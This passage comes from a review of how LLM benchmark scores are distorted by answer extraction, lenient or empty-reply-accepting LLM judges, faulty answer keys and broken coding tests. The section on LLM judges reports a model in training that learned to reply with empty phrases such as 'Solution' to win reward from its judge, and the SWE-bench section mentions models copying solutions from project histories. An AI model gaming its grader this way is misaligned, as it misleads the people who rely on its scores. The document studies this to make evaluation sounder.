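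| Prompt | Pattern matching | Trained extractor | Likelihood | Replies that no pattern matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.8% | 59.7% | 58.3% | 5.5% |
| Reasoning first | 57.6% | 60.3% | not possible | 8.2% |
| Letter only | 57.7% | 58.0% | 57.8% | 0.6% |
| Five examples | 60.3% | 60.7% | 60.5% | 0.8% |

With pattern matching, reasoning appeared to make no difference, since the models scored 57.6% with it and 57.7% without it. With the extractor, reasoning raised the score from 58.0% to 60.3%. Pattern matching hid this gain because it was less reliable on the longer replies the models gave when they reasoned.

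The effect was much larger for some models. Under pattern matching, reasoning seemed to lower Mistral-7B's score from 57.4% to 53.0%, but under the extractor the two scores were almost identical, at 58.1% and 58.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, which kept to the format better, changing the reading method moved the score with reasoning by only 0.6 points. The gain from reasoning also varied by subject. Under the extractor, it was 3.6 points in science and mathematics, and there was no gain in the humanities.

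To check the readings, four people read 1,000 of the replies, 250 from each prompt, without seeing the reference answers. They recorded the letter each reply gave as its final answer, or marked the reply as having no valid answer. The next table shows how closely each method agreed with these readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

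| Prompt | Pattern matching | Larger extractor | Smaller extractor | Likelihood | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.7 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 74.7 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning first | 84.3 | 89.7 | 90.3 | not possible | 97.0 |
| Letter only | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 94.1 | 98.7 |
| Five examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 90.4 | 100.0 |

With the plain prompt, likelihood scoring gave an average score within two points of the other methods, but its agreement with people was only 74.7. It must often have recorded a different letter from the one in the model's reply, with the errors that raised the score roughly cancelling those that lowered it. A plausible average is therefore weak evidence that a method reads individual answers correctly.

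The human readings also show that many of the replies the patterns missed had no valid answer to recover. Readers found none in 29 of the 250 reasoning replies. Eleven contradicted themselves, ten hit the study's 512-token limit, seven didn't engage with the options and one was a refusal. This helps explain why the extractor raised the score by only 2.7 points, although the patterns had missed 8.2% of replies.

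### Extractors that answer the question themselves

A trained extractor can also accept replies that it should mark as invalid. When xFinder disagreed with the human readers, it had most often chosen a letter for a reply they considered invalid. Molfese and colleagues tested this with 2,000 doctored replies. In half of them, the reasoning supported one option but the reply ended with another. The larger extractor marked 1.9% of these as invalid, and the smaller one 0.6%. In the other half, the reasoning supported several options at once. The larger extractor marked 10.9% of these as invalid, and the smaller one 0.9%.

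The first kind of failure may matter less than these figures suggest, because a lenient reading raises the score only when the final letter is correct. In one real example, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then answered "B. Africa". A strict reader would call that reply invalid and a lenient one would read it as B, but both would mark it wrong.

More worryingly, an extractor can supply an answer of its own. Molfese and colleagues tested xFinder on replies that listed every option and said that one of them was correct, without choosing. On MMLU-Redux, the larger extractor picked a letter for 58.9% of these replies, and 68.2% of its picks were right, so about 40% of the replies would have been marked correct. In another version, which listed all the options after "The correct option is:", the smaller extractor picked a letter 96.9% of the time but was right only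 23.1% of the time, about the same as random guessing. The larger extractor seems to have been solving the questions, while the smaller one was mostly guessing.

Real replies are rarely this empty, so the effect on ordinary scores is probably much smaller. But the error still weakens one of the paper's arguments. Molfese and colleagues suggest that the models' true science scores may be even higher than those measured with the extractor, because the extractor agrees with people less than people agree with each other. If its most common error is to extract answers where people find none, correcting that error would lower the scores or leave them unchanged. The 2.3-point benefit from reasoning may also be slightly overstated, since the reasoning prompt produced the most invalid replies.

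### Misreadings that look like discoveries

When a scoring program misreads an answer, the error does not show up in a count of unreadable replies, and it can look like a real finding about the model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and asked them to end with a line stating the answer. Their scoring program ignored this line and took the last option mentioned in the reply. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program recorded one of the rejected options. On one set of questions, this gave the newly trained model a false advantage of 29.8 points, because the models it was compared with wrote longer explanations.

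Kirouane and Petrocheilos now read the requested line first, search the rest of the reply only if that line is missing, and report how often it is missing. They also found a smaller fault that tests in English would not have exposed. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, so the program read 17.500 as seventeen and a half and marked five correct answers wrong.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the prompt asked models to add a source marker to their answers, but the scoring program treated the marker as part of the answer and marked correct replies wrong. The program counted 154 of 400 replies as correct without a hint and none with a misleading hint, so the hint appeared to lower accuracy by 38.5 percentage points. When the researchers deleted the marker and ran the same program again, all 800 replies were correct.

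### Larger and newer models

Molfese and colleagues expected larger models to behave like the ones they tested. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. They then compared the marks given by pattern matching with those given by a language model, which had agreed with human readers on 97.5% of a sample.

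On multiple-choice tests, most of the medium and large models nearly always wrote the requested line, but they could still lose marks. Qwen3-32B lost 23.8 points on average, of which only 0.5 came from replies with no readable line. The pattern captured everything after "Final answer:", and the marking code required an exact match with the letter, so a reply that gave both the letter and the text of the option would fail. Llama-3-70B lost only 1.1 points on multiple choice, but on a benchmark of competition mathematics the pattern found no answer in 92.1% of its replies. The figure for the 8-billion-parameter version was only 18.5%, so a larger model's answers aren't always easier to extract.

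Losses can be small when the patterns suit the models. *ABCD* (2026) could read about 98% of most models' replies on MMLU-Pro with its main patterns. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) failed to find a readable option in just 1.5% of 345,600 multiple-choice replies, and in at most 4.2% for any one model. On tests like these, unread answers can lower a score by only a few points, which matters little when comparing weak and strong models but is enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores.

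### When probabilities reveal more than a reply

Likelihood scoring can work better than reading what a model writes, although the studies so far make it look like a poor substitute. It can be the better method for a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-NeoX-20B, which could answer ARC's science questions but not pick the letter of the right answer, is one such model.

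Gu and colleagues found the same pattern across their 15 base models. On the harder part of ARC, the eight weakest models scored close to chance when they had to predict a letter, but above chance when the software compared the texts of the options. The strongest model, Llama-3-70B, did better with letters (93.7%) than with texts (69.0%). OLMo-7B made the switch during training. It began to handle lettered options only after about 400 billion tokens, and until then anyone looking only at its letter scores on MMLU would have concluded that it was learning nothing.

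Their standard therefore runs both formats and keeps the better score for each model. This slightly favours luck, but using a single format would make unfamiliarity with lettered questions look like a lack of knowledge. The format can change a score considerably. Llama-3-8B scored 60.2% on this part of ARC in Hugging Face's ranking, which compared answer texts, and 78.6% in Meta's own report, which used letters, although both used 25 examples in the prompt.

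Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that asking a model questions can also hide its knowledge of language. They tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. In one task, they compared the probabilities the model gave to "arrow" and "interview" after the words "The archer released the". They then asked the model in a prompt which word was more likely to come next. They also compared the two methods on predicting the last word of a sentence and on recognising grammatical sentences.

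Reading the probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking the model. The exceptions included two GPT-3.5 models that did well when asked about plausible words. Most of the six models had had some training on instructions, so the problem isn't confined to base models. But Hu and Levy tested no chat models and gave no examples in their prompts, so their result may not hold for current systems. They conclude only that a model's failure when asked about its language does not prove that it lacks the knowledge.

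Models with full instruction training usually do better when they write an answer than when they are scored by likelihood. Across the 36 models that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested, the average MMLU score was 39.9% with likelihood scoring, 59.4% when the model wrote only its answer, and 62.0% when it could reason first, so most of the gap existed without any reasoning. Molfese and colleagues, however, found a gap of less than two points between likelihood scoring and the extractor with their plain prompt. The results probably differ because the two teams computed likelihood differently. Molfese and colleagues compared the probabilities of single letters at the point where the model would answer, while Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the probabilities of complete candidate answers.

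### What evaluators do now

Evaluators still use likelihood scoring for base models, especially during training. For chat and reasoning models, most evaluators have the model write a reply and then look for the answer in it. They often have no alternative, because many commercial services don't provide the probabilities that likelihood scoring requires.

Many evaluators combine patterns with a language model. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) tries patterns first and sends a language model only the replies they can't read. This takes little compute, but it doesn't correct cases where a pattern has picked out the wrong text. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, pattern-based marks on multiple-choice questions were right 88.8% of the time. Using their own trained marker for the replies the patterns couldn't read raised this only to 90.5%,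 while using it for every reply gave 97.7%. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) instead has a language model read every reply and uses patterns as the fallback.

Some evaluators return to pattern matching after checking an LLM judge. The multilingual study with 345,600 replies chose letter matching because its LLM judge had accepted too many wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) chose an LLM judge after comparing both methods with 1,200 human readings. Neither method is always better, but a sample of human readings can show which one works better for a given benchmark.

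Such a check can be quick. *LogicSkills* (2026) sampled 100 replies, both right and wrong, along with the extracted answers. A first check flagged five, and a person who reviewed those five and ten others found only one clear extraction error. For a comparison between models, the sample should include every model and prompt, because an extractor that works well on one model's replies may make mistakes on another's.

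The evaluator also has to decide what to do with replies that remain unclear. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) returns an error when a reply contains conflicting answers, which avoids wrong readings but leaves more replies unread. *ABCD* assigns a random option when it finds no answer, so a model gets some credit for replies that don't contain one. Marking these replies wrong is simpler and easier to interpret, as long as the evaluator has first checked them for answers the software missed.

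### Is following the format part of the task?

One might object that these losses are deserved. If the prompt asks for "Answer:" and a letter, a model that writes something else has not followed instructions, and a program that depends on its output would fail too. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, marks unreadable answers wrong so that every model's score covers the same questions and no model can improve its percentage by declining the hard ones.

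The objection is right about benchmarks that test whether models follow instructions. IFEval, for example, gives models instructions that a program can verify, and *ReFormBench* (2026) tests whether they can correct the format of an earlier reply. In such tests, a correct fact in the wrong format is a failure. A medical exam or a mathematics test has a different purpose, and readers will take a low score to mean that the model is weak in that subject.

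An unreadable reply doesn't always mean that the model disobeyed. Molfese and colleagues' plain prompt set no format, so the 5.5% of replies that their patterns missed broke no rule. The models with the source markers lost marks because they followed the instructions. The objection is stronger for the reasoning prompt, which specified the last line, but even there a reader can't tell from a single score whether the model chose the wrong option or wrote the right one in the wrong form.

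Models that do a task well don't always follow the required answer format. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) found that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model broke the format in 65% of its replies about individual papers and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 42%, while a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model followed it every time. The models' ranking on format was unrelated to the overall quality of their work, so the researchers repaired the format before scoring and reported compliance separately. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) also recommends reporting the two abilities separately.

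Yang (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, similarly separates whether a reply contains an answer that can be judged from whether that answer is right. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 replies from Qwen models on competition mathematics ended without a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 from DeepSeek models. Those replies should stay in the total as failures. This also addresses the concern behind *JMed48k*, because an evaluator can reread badly formatted replies and still count every question, so leaving hard questions blank doesn't raise a model's score.

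## Deciding whether the answer is correct

Once the software has found a model's answer, it has to check whether the answer is correct. This is easy when the answer is a single letter but harder when it is longer. The table lists six marking rules, from strictest to most lenient, with invented examples. Each of the first five rules rejects a correct answer that the next rule would accept.

| Rule | Accepts an answer if | Reference | Correct answer it rejects |
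|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | every character is the same | Marie Curie | Madame Marie Curie |
| Word overlap | enough of the words are the same | 9.81 | 9.8 |
| Numerical tolerance | the numbers are within, say, 1% | x² − 1 | (x − 1)(x + 1) |
| Symbolic equivalence | algebra software finds the expressions equal | myocardial infarction | heart attack |
| Answer matching | a language model finds that it means the same as the reference | 23, for "Name a prime between 20 and 30" | 29 |
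| LLM judge without a reference | a language model thinks it is right | none | a right answer to a question the judge gets wrong |

The lenient rules also make mistakes. "Prices rose by 12%" shares three of its four words with "Prices fell by 12%", and a 1% tolerance around the year 1945 accepts every year from 1926 to 1964. The best rule therefore depends on the kind of answer. For names and short facts, a list of accepted synonyms makes exact match less rigid, as *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, though someone has to compile the list.

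### One wrong token can lose all the credit

Exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a model gets each token right with probability a, and errors are independent, then

probability that all L tokens are right = a^L

At 90% accuracy per token, a ten-token answer is fully right 0.9^10 of the time, or about 35%.

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully right |
|---|---|
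| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test marks a ten-token answer correct only when every token is right, a model with 90% accuracy per token would get about 35% of answers right, assuming errors are independent. A model that improved steadily from 70% to 99% per token would go from about 3% of answers right to about 90%, so it would seem to go from almost no skill to near mastery. Real errors are rarely independent, so these figures are only illustrations. With 90% accuracy per token, the share of fully correct answers could be anything from zero (if every answer has exactly one wrong token) to 90% (if all the wrong tokens fall in the same tenth of the answers).

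This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seem absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. For example, a model with 13 billion parameters got 8% of three-digit additions right, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing marking had created most of the jumps. They rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to make the answer right, and reported that performance improved smoothly with model size.

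Later work supports only part of their claim. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, objects that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Wei and colleagues had already tried partial-credit measures on three tasks and still found jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) reports jumps on MMLU and a Chinese exam even with measures based on the model's probabilities. The survey also describes a 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who trained the same small networks hundreds of times from different random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed, and the chance of success rose smoothly with size. A curve drawn from one run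 per size could therefore jump under any marking rule.

An all-or-nothing score near zero on long answers is weak evidence that a model has no skill. A partial-credit score alongside it shows how close the model came. The all-or-nothing score still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, as with a bank account number, which is useless if one digit is wrong.

### Answer matching compared with human graders

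Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how often different marking methods reach the right verdict. They used Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of verdicts on which two markers agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance, given how often they mark answers correct. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a useless marker accepts every answer. The marker agrees with the true verdict on 70% of answers, but its π is about −0.18.

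They began with the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers symbolic software can check. The next table shows how well each method's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with that software.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
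| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of each option's text | 0.07 |

The figure for multiple choice is low because picking the right option was a poor guide to whether the model could produce the answer unaided, not because the software misread the letters. In 85% of the disagreements, the multiple-choice test gave credit and the model's free answer was wrong. The true-or-false method gave nearly the same average score as answer matching (about 50% against 52%) but often credited different questions, so again many individual verdicts were wrong even though the average was believable.

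Software can't check most answers on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, so two of the researchers graded about 800 replies on each benchmark by hand. The replies came from four models that had seen the questions without the options. The graders compared each reply with the reference answer, often using web searches and calculators. For the final comparison, they kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

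On both benchmarks, answer matching with a model as small as Qwen3-4B agreed with a human grader almost as well as the other human did, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models were within the range of human disagreement. Judges without a reference agreed less well with humans, and multiple choice agreed least. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong answers they had accepted. The agreement with human graders is good evidence that models can compare an answer with a reference, but not that the references are right, because the human graders relied on them too.

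### Questions that a model can answer from the options alone

Models get undeserved credit on multiple-choice tests partly because the options contain clues. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on options it had not seen.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from options alone | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
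| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |

Three of these benchmarks were meant to fix older ones. A model could often answer the original TruthfulQA by picking the odd one out, so the second version has only one wrong option per question. The trained model still chose correctly 83% of the time. GoldenSwag is a set of HellaSwag questions selected to reduce such shortcuts, but the trained model scored 87% on it, even higher than on HellaSwag. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo. The extra options lowered the score from guessing but also left more clues, so the trained model's lead over guessing grew from 14 points to 31.

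These figures show how much the options reveal about the answer, but ordinary models may not use all of that information. Without the special training, the same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Still, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20 points on the GPQA-Diamond questions that the graders kept, and the best of the tested models got about 60%. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the ranking, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B and WizardLM 2 fell. The standard protocol had made these scores too high as a measure of what a model can answer unaided.

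Answer matching suits questions with one short, specific answer. It can't work for questions that depend on their options, such as "Which of the following is correct?" A first automatic filter for suitable questions kept only about 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000. It removed many law, psychology and history questions, so a filtered benchmark leans towards science and mathematics. If a question has several right answers, the evaluator needs a reference for each. Translations, summaries, proofs and programs need other methods, such as a detailed marking guide or running the code. Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than comparing it with a reference. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, software can find the loop quickly, but comparing the drawing with a reference network can be very hard and would reject other valid answers.

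Evaluating 17 models with answer matching cost about the same as with multiple choice, or less, because the models wrote longer replies when they had options to consider.

### How LLM judges go wrong

An LLM judge can accept a reply that contains no answer, even when it has the reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a model they were training began to reply only with phrases such as "Solution" (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge used to reward it, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these replies correct. The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten replies that contained no answer, including a blank space and a colon. The table shows how often each judge accepted these replies on questions from many subjects.

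| Judge | "Thought process:" | Average over ten empty replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.7% |

These results don't contradict the high agreement that Chandak and colleagues found, because they tested ordinary attempts to answer, not replies designed to fool the matcher. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that a model that scores high only on answer matching raises suspicion. When no one is trying to fool the matcher, an empty reply is most likely when a token limit cuts the model off after its opening line. An evaluator can mark such replies wrong without sending them to the judge.

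The larger Qwen judge did much worse than the smaller one. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the reference and the reply, substantially reduced the errors. This suggests that a capable judge sometimes solves the question itself and credits the reply with its own answer, as the larger xFinder extractor seemed to do. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse. Further training worked best. Zhao, Liu and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 solutions, labelled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the empty replies. The smaller of these judges also agreed closely with people on 500 ordinary replies (Cohen's kappa of 0.90 out of 1).

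A judge's verdict can also depend on how the evaluator words the instruction. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items with pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each instruction unchanged so they could subtract the disagreement that occurs without rewording.

Rewording lowered a judge's agreement with itself by 5.7 points when it judged whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when it rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Reducing those ratings to "high" and "low" cut the 18.1-point drop to 7.4, so most of the instability came from the five-point scale. The effects were smaller when the judge chose between two passages or two responses, and the study could not establish that they exceeded two points, its threshold for practical importance. Within the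 Qwen3 family, larger judges were not consistently steadier.

JudgeSense measures how stable a judge's verdicts are, so a judge that is always wrong in the same way gets a perfect score. Its judges also had no reference answers, and having them would probably make their verdicts steadier. The evidence favours giving the judge a reference answer, asking for a yes-or-no verdict, and using one fixed prompt for every model.

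### When the answer key is wrong

Even a perfect marker gives wrong results if the reference answer is wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated from these 5,700 questions, known as MMLU-Redux, that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. Some questions are unclear, some have no correct option or more than one, and some have the wrong answer in the key. In formal logic, one question's key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, though the two mean the same thing.

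Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of its questions and the wrong answer marked as correct in about 30%. When Gema and colleagues counted only the questions without faults, Llama 3.1 405B's virology score rose from 57% to 93%, and its rank rose from 16th to first.

Faulty questions can't fully explain some of their other comparisons. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43% when they removed the faulty questions. Removing those questions could lower the score that much only if they made up more than 80% of the test, far above the rate in virology. The original scores came from HELM, so the drop may come from a difference in how the two tests were run.

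Errors in the answer key lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. A model that always answered correctly would be marked wrong on every question with a wrong key, while one that guessed among four options would still match the key a quarter of the time. But a model that has memorised the key gets credit for the wrong answer. On law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and Gema and colleagues suspect that the questions were in those models' training data.

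### When the tests reject working code

Coding benchmarks usually run tests on a program instead of comparing it with an answer, but those tests can also be wrong. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and its solution must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500 that seemed fair.

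*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) explained why OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
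| Tests check for features missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the original programmer fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

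OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks it found number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall parts of some tasks or their solutions, and this contamination was its second reason for abandoning the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

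OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. By then, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, based on a separate audit of the whole set.

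Most of the faults OpenAI lists would lower scores: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements, and descriptions that mislead. But some tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. This was the engineers' most common diagnosis for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' for 4.1%. Models can also pass some of the tasks counted as broken. If the broken 30% were all impossible, no model could score above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of them, through weak tests, memory, good guesses or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

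CAIS and AISI used SWE-Bench Pro in the studies of scaffolds and token budgets described earlier. The faulty tasks probably distort their comparisons less than they distort the absolute scores, because each model attempted the same tasks under every condition.

Passing the tests also doesn't make a solution good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written solutions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their rejecting 32% of the original human solutions. They rejected some for poor style, which the tests don't measure, and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. METR adds that the models, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to feedback.

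The maintainers also looked at 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's solutions came from several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of their failures were probably real. When models improve, faulty tests cause a larger share of the failures, as happened with CORE-Bench's grader.

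### Correcting a score from a hand-checked sample

An evaluator who can't eliminate a marker's errors can still estimate how they affect the score. Rogan and Gladen published a method for doing this in 1978, for imperfect measures such as medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The method works for any marker that marks each answer right or wrong.

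Let θ be the model's true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the marker accepts, and c the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The observed score counts the right answers it accepts and the wrong answers it accepts:

observed = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

observed = (s + c − 1)θ + (1 − c)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

An observed score can be too low or too high, depending on the marker's errors. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of 1,000 questions. If the marker accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 98% of wrong ones, true accuracy is (0.60 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 65.9%. The model got 659 questions right, and the marker accepted 593 of those answers plus 7 wrong ones. If the marker instead accepts every right answer but rejects only 90% of wrong ones, true accuracy is (0.60 − 0.10)/(1.00 − 0.10), or 55.6%.

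It can also depend on the model. The two kinds of error cancel when

θ = (1 − c) / ((1 − s) + (1 − c))

For the first marker, the two kinds of error cancel out when a model's true accuracy is 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. The marker scores models below 17% too high and models above it too low, because a stronger model gives more right answers that could be wrongly rejected and fewer wrong answers that could be wrongly accepted. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a more lenient judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects only 70% of wrong ones, which scores every model below 75% too high. So on the same test, false negatives can outweigh false positives for a strong model but not for a weak one.

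The evaluator can estimate s and c by having people mark a random sample of replies without seeing the automatic marker's verdicts. Then s is the share of human-approved answers that the marker accepted, and c is the share of human-rejected answers that it rejected. The sample must include both replies the marker accepted and replies it rejected. Rechecking only the rejected replies can reveal false negatives but not false positives, so any corrections can only raise the score.

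A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. With n questions in the test, m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong answers in the hand-checked sample, the variance of the corrected score is roughly

[observed(1 − observed)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

In the first example, with 1,000 questions and 100 right and 100 wrong answers checked by hand, the 95% interval is about 60% to 72%. Even 200 hand-checked answers are barely enough to show that the observed 60% was too low. Most of the uncertainty comes from s, so further checking should focus on right answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest checking about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

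Comparing two conditions takes even more checking, because each has its own errors. With 48 hand-checked replies per condition, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) narrowed the corrected difference only to between −14.6 and +19.7 points. A poor marker makes the problem worse. If s and c are both 60%, the formula divides by 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed score becomes a five-point error in the corrected score.

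*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that an evaluator can reuse s and c for another model only by assuming that the marker treats both models' replies alike. As with extractors, checking replies from every model in the comparison is safer. The checkers should also answer a few questions themselves, since comparing replies with the answer key would repeat any mistakes in the key.

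## Telling a fragile model from a fragile scoring method

A score can change with the wording of the prompt for two reasons. The model may do the task worse under some wordings, in which case users will notice too. Or it may do the task equally well under all of them, but the scoring software misses more of its correct answers under some wordings than others.

The best-known evidence of such changes comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which altered only the formatting of prompts: the punctuation after words like "Passage", the spacing, the capital letters and the numbering of options. It used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's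 accuracy varied by 76 points.

No format was good for every model. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Signs of a marking problem

Sclar and colleagues obtained those figures with likelihood scoring, which always yields a valid option. They also tried having the model write a reply and checking whether it began with the expected answer. With this method, the median gap between formats grew to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy correlated with the share of replies that began with any valid option, right or wrong (0.64 to 0.96). Much of the variation therefore came from replies that the rule could not match to any option, whether or not the model knew the answer.

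One task was to decide which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. Under likelihood scoring, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. With written replies, removing them lowered accuracy from 61% to 33%, in what appears to be the same pair of formats. If the colons had made the model worse at recognising stereotypes, accuracy should have been lower with them under both scoring methods. The 4% score is also far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the colons raised the probability of a label that was rarely correct.

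### The same templates with a different marker

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether better marking would remove the variation. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, their option labels (letters or numbers) and how they asked for the answer. The study compared the usual marking methods with an LLM judge. The usual methods were likelihood scoring for multiple choice, word overlap for NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and a rule-based check for MATH (competition problems). The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was given the question, the reference answer and the model's reply.

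On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 28 percentage points under likelihood scoring. With the judge, it was half a point, and average accuracy was 90%. Model rankings also varied less between templates. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship.

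| Benchmark | Models compared | Usual marking | LLM judge |
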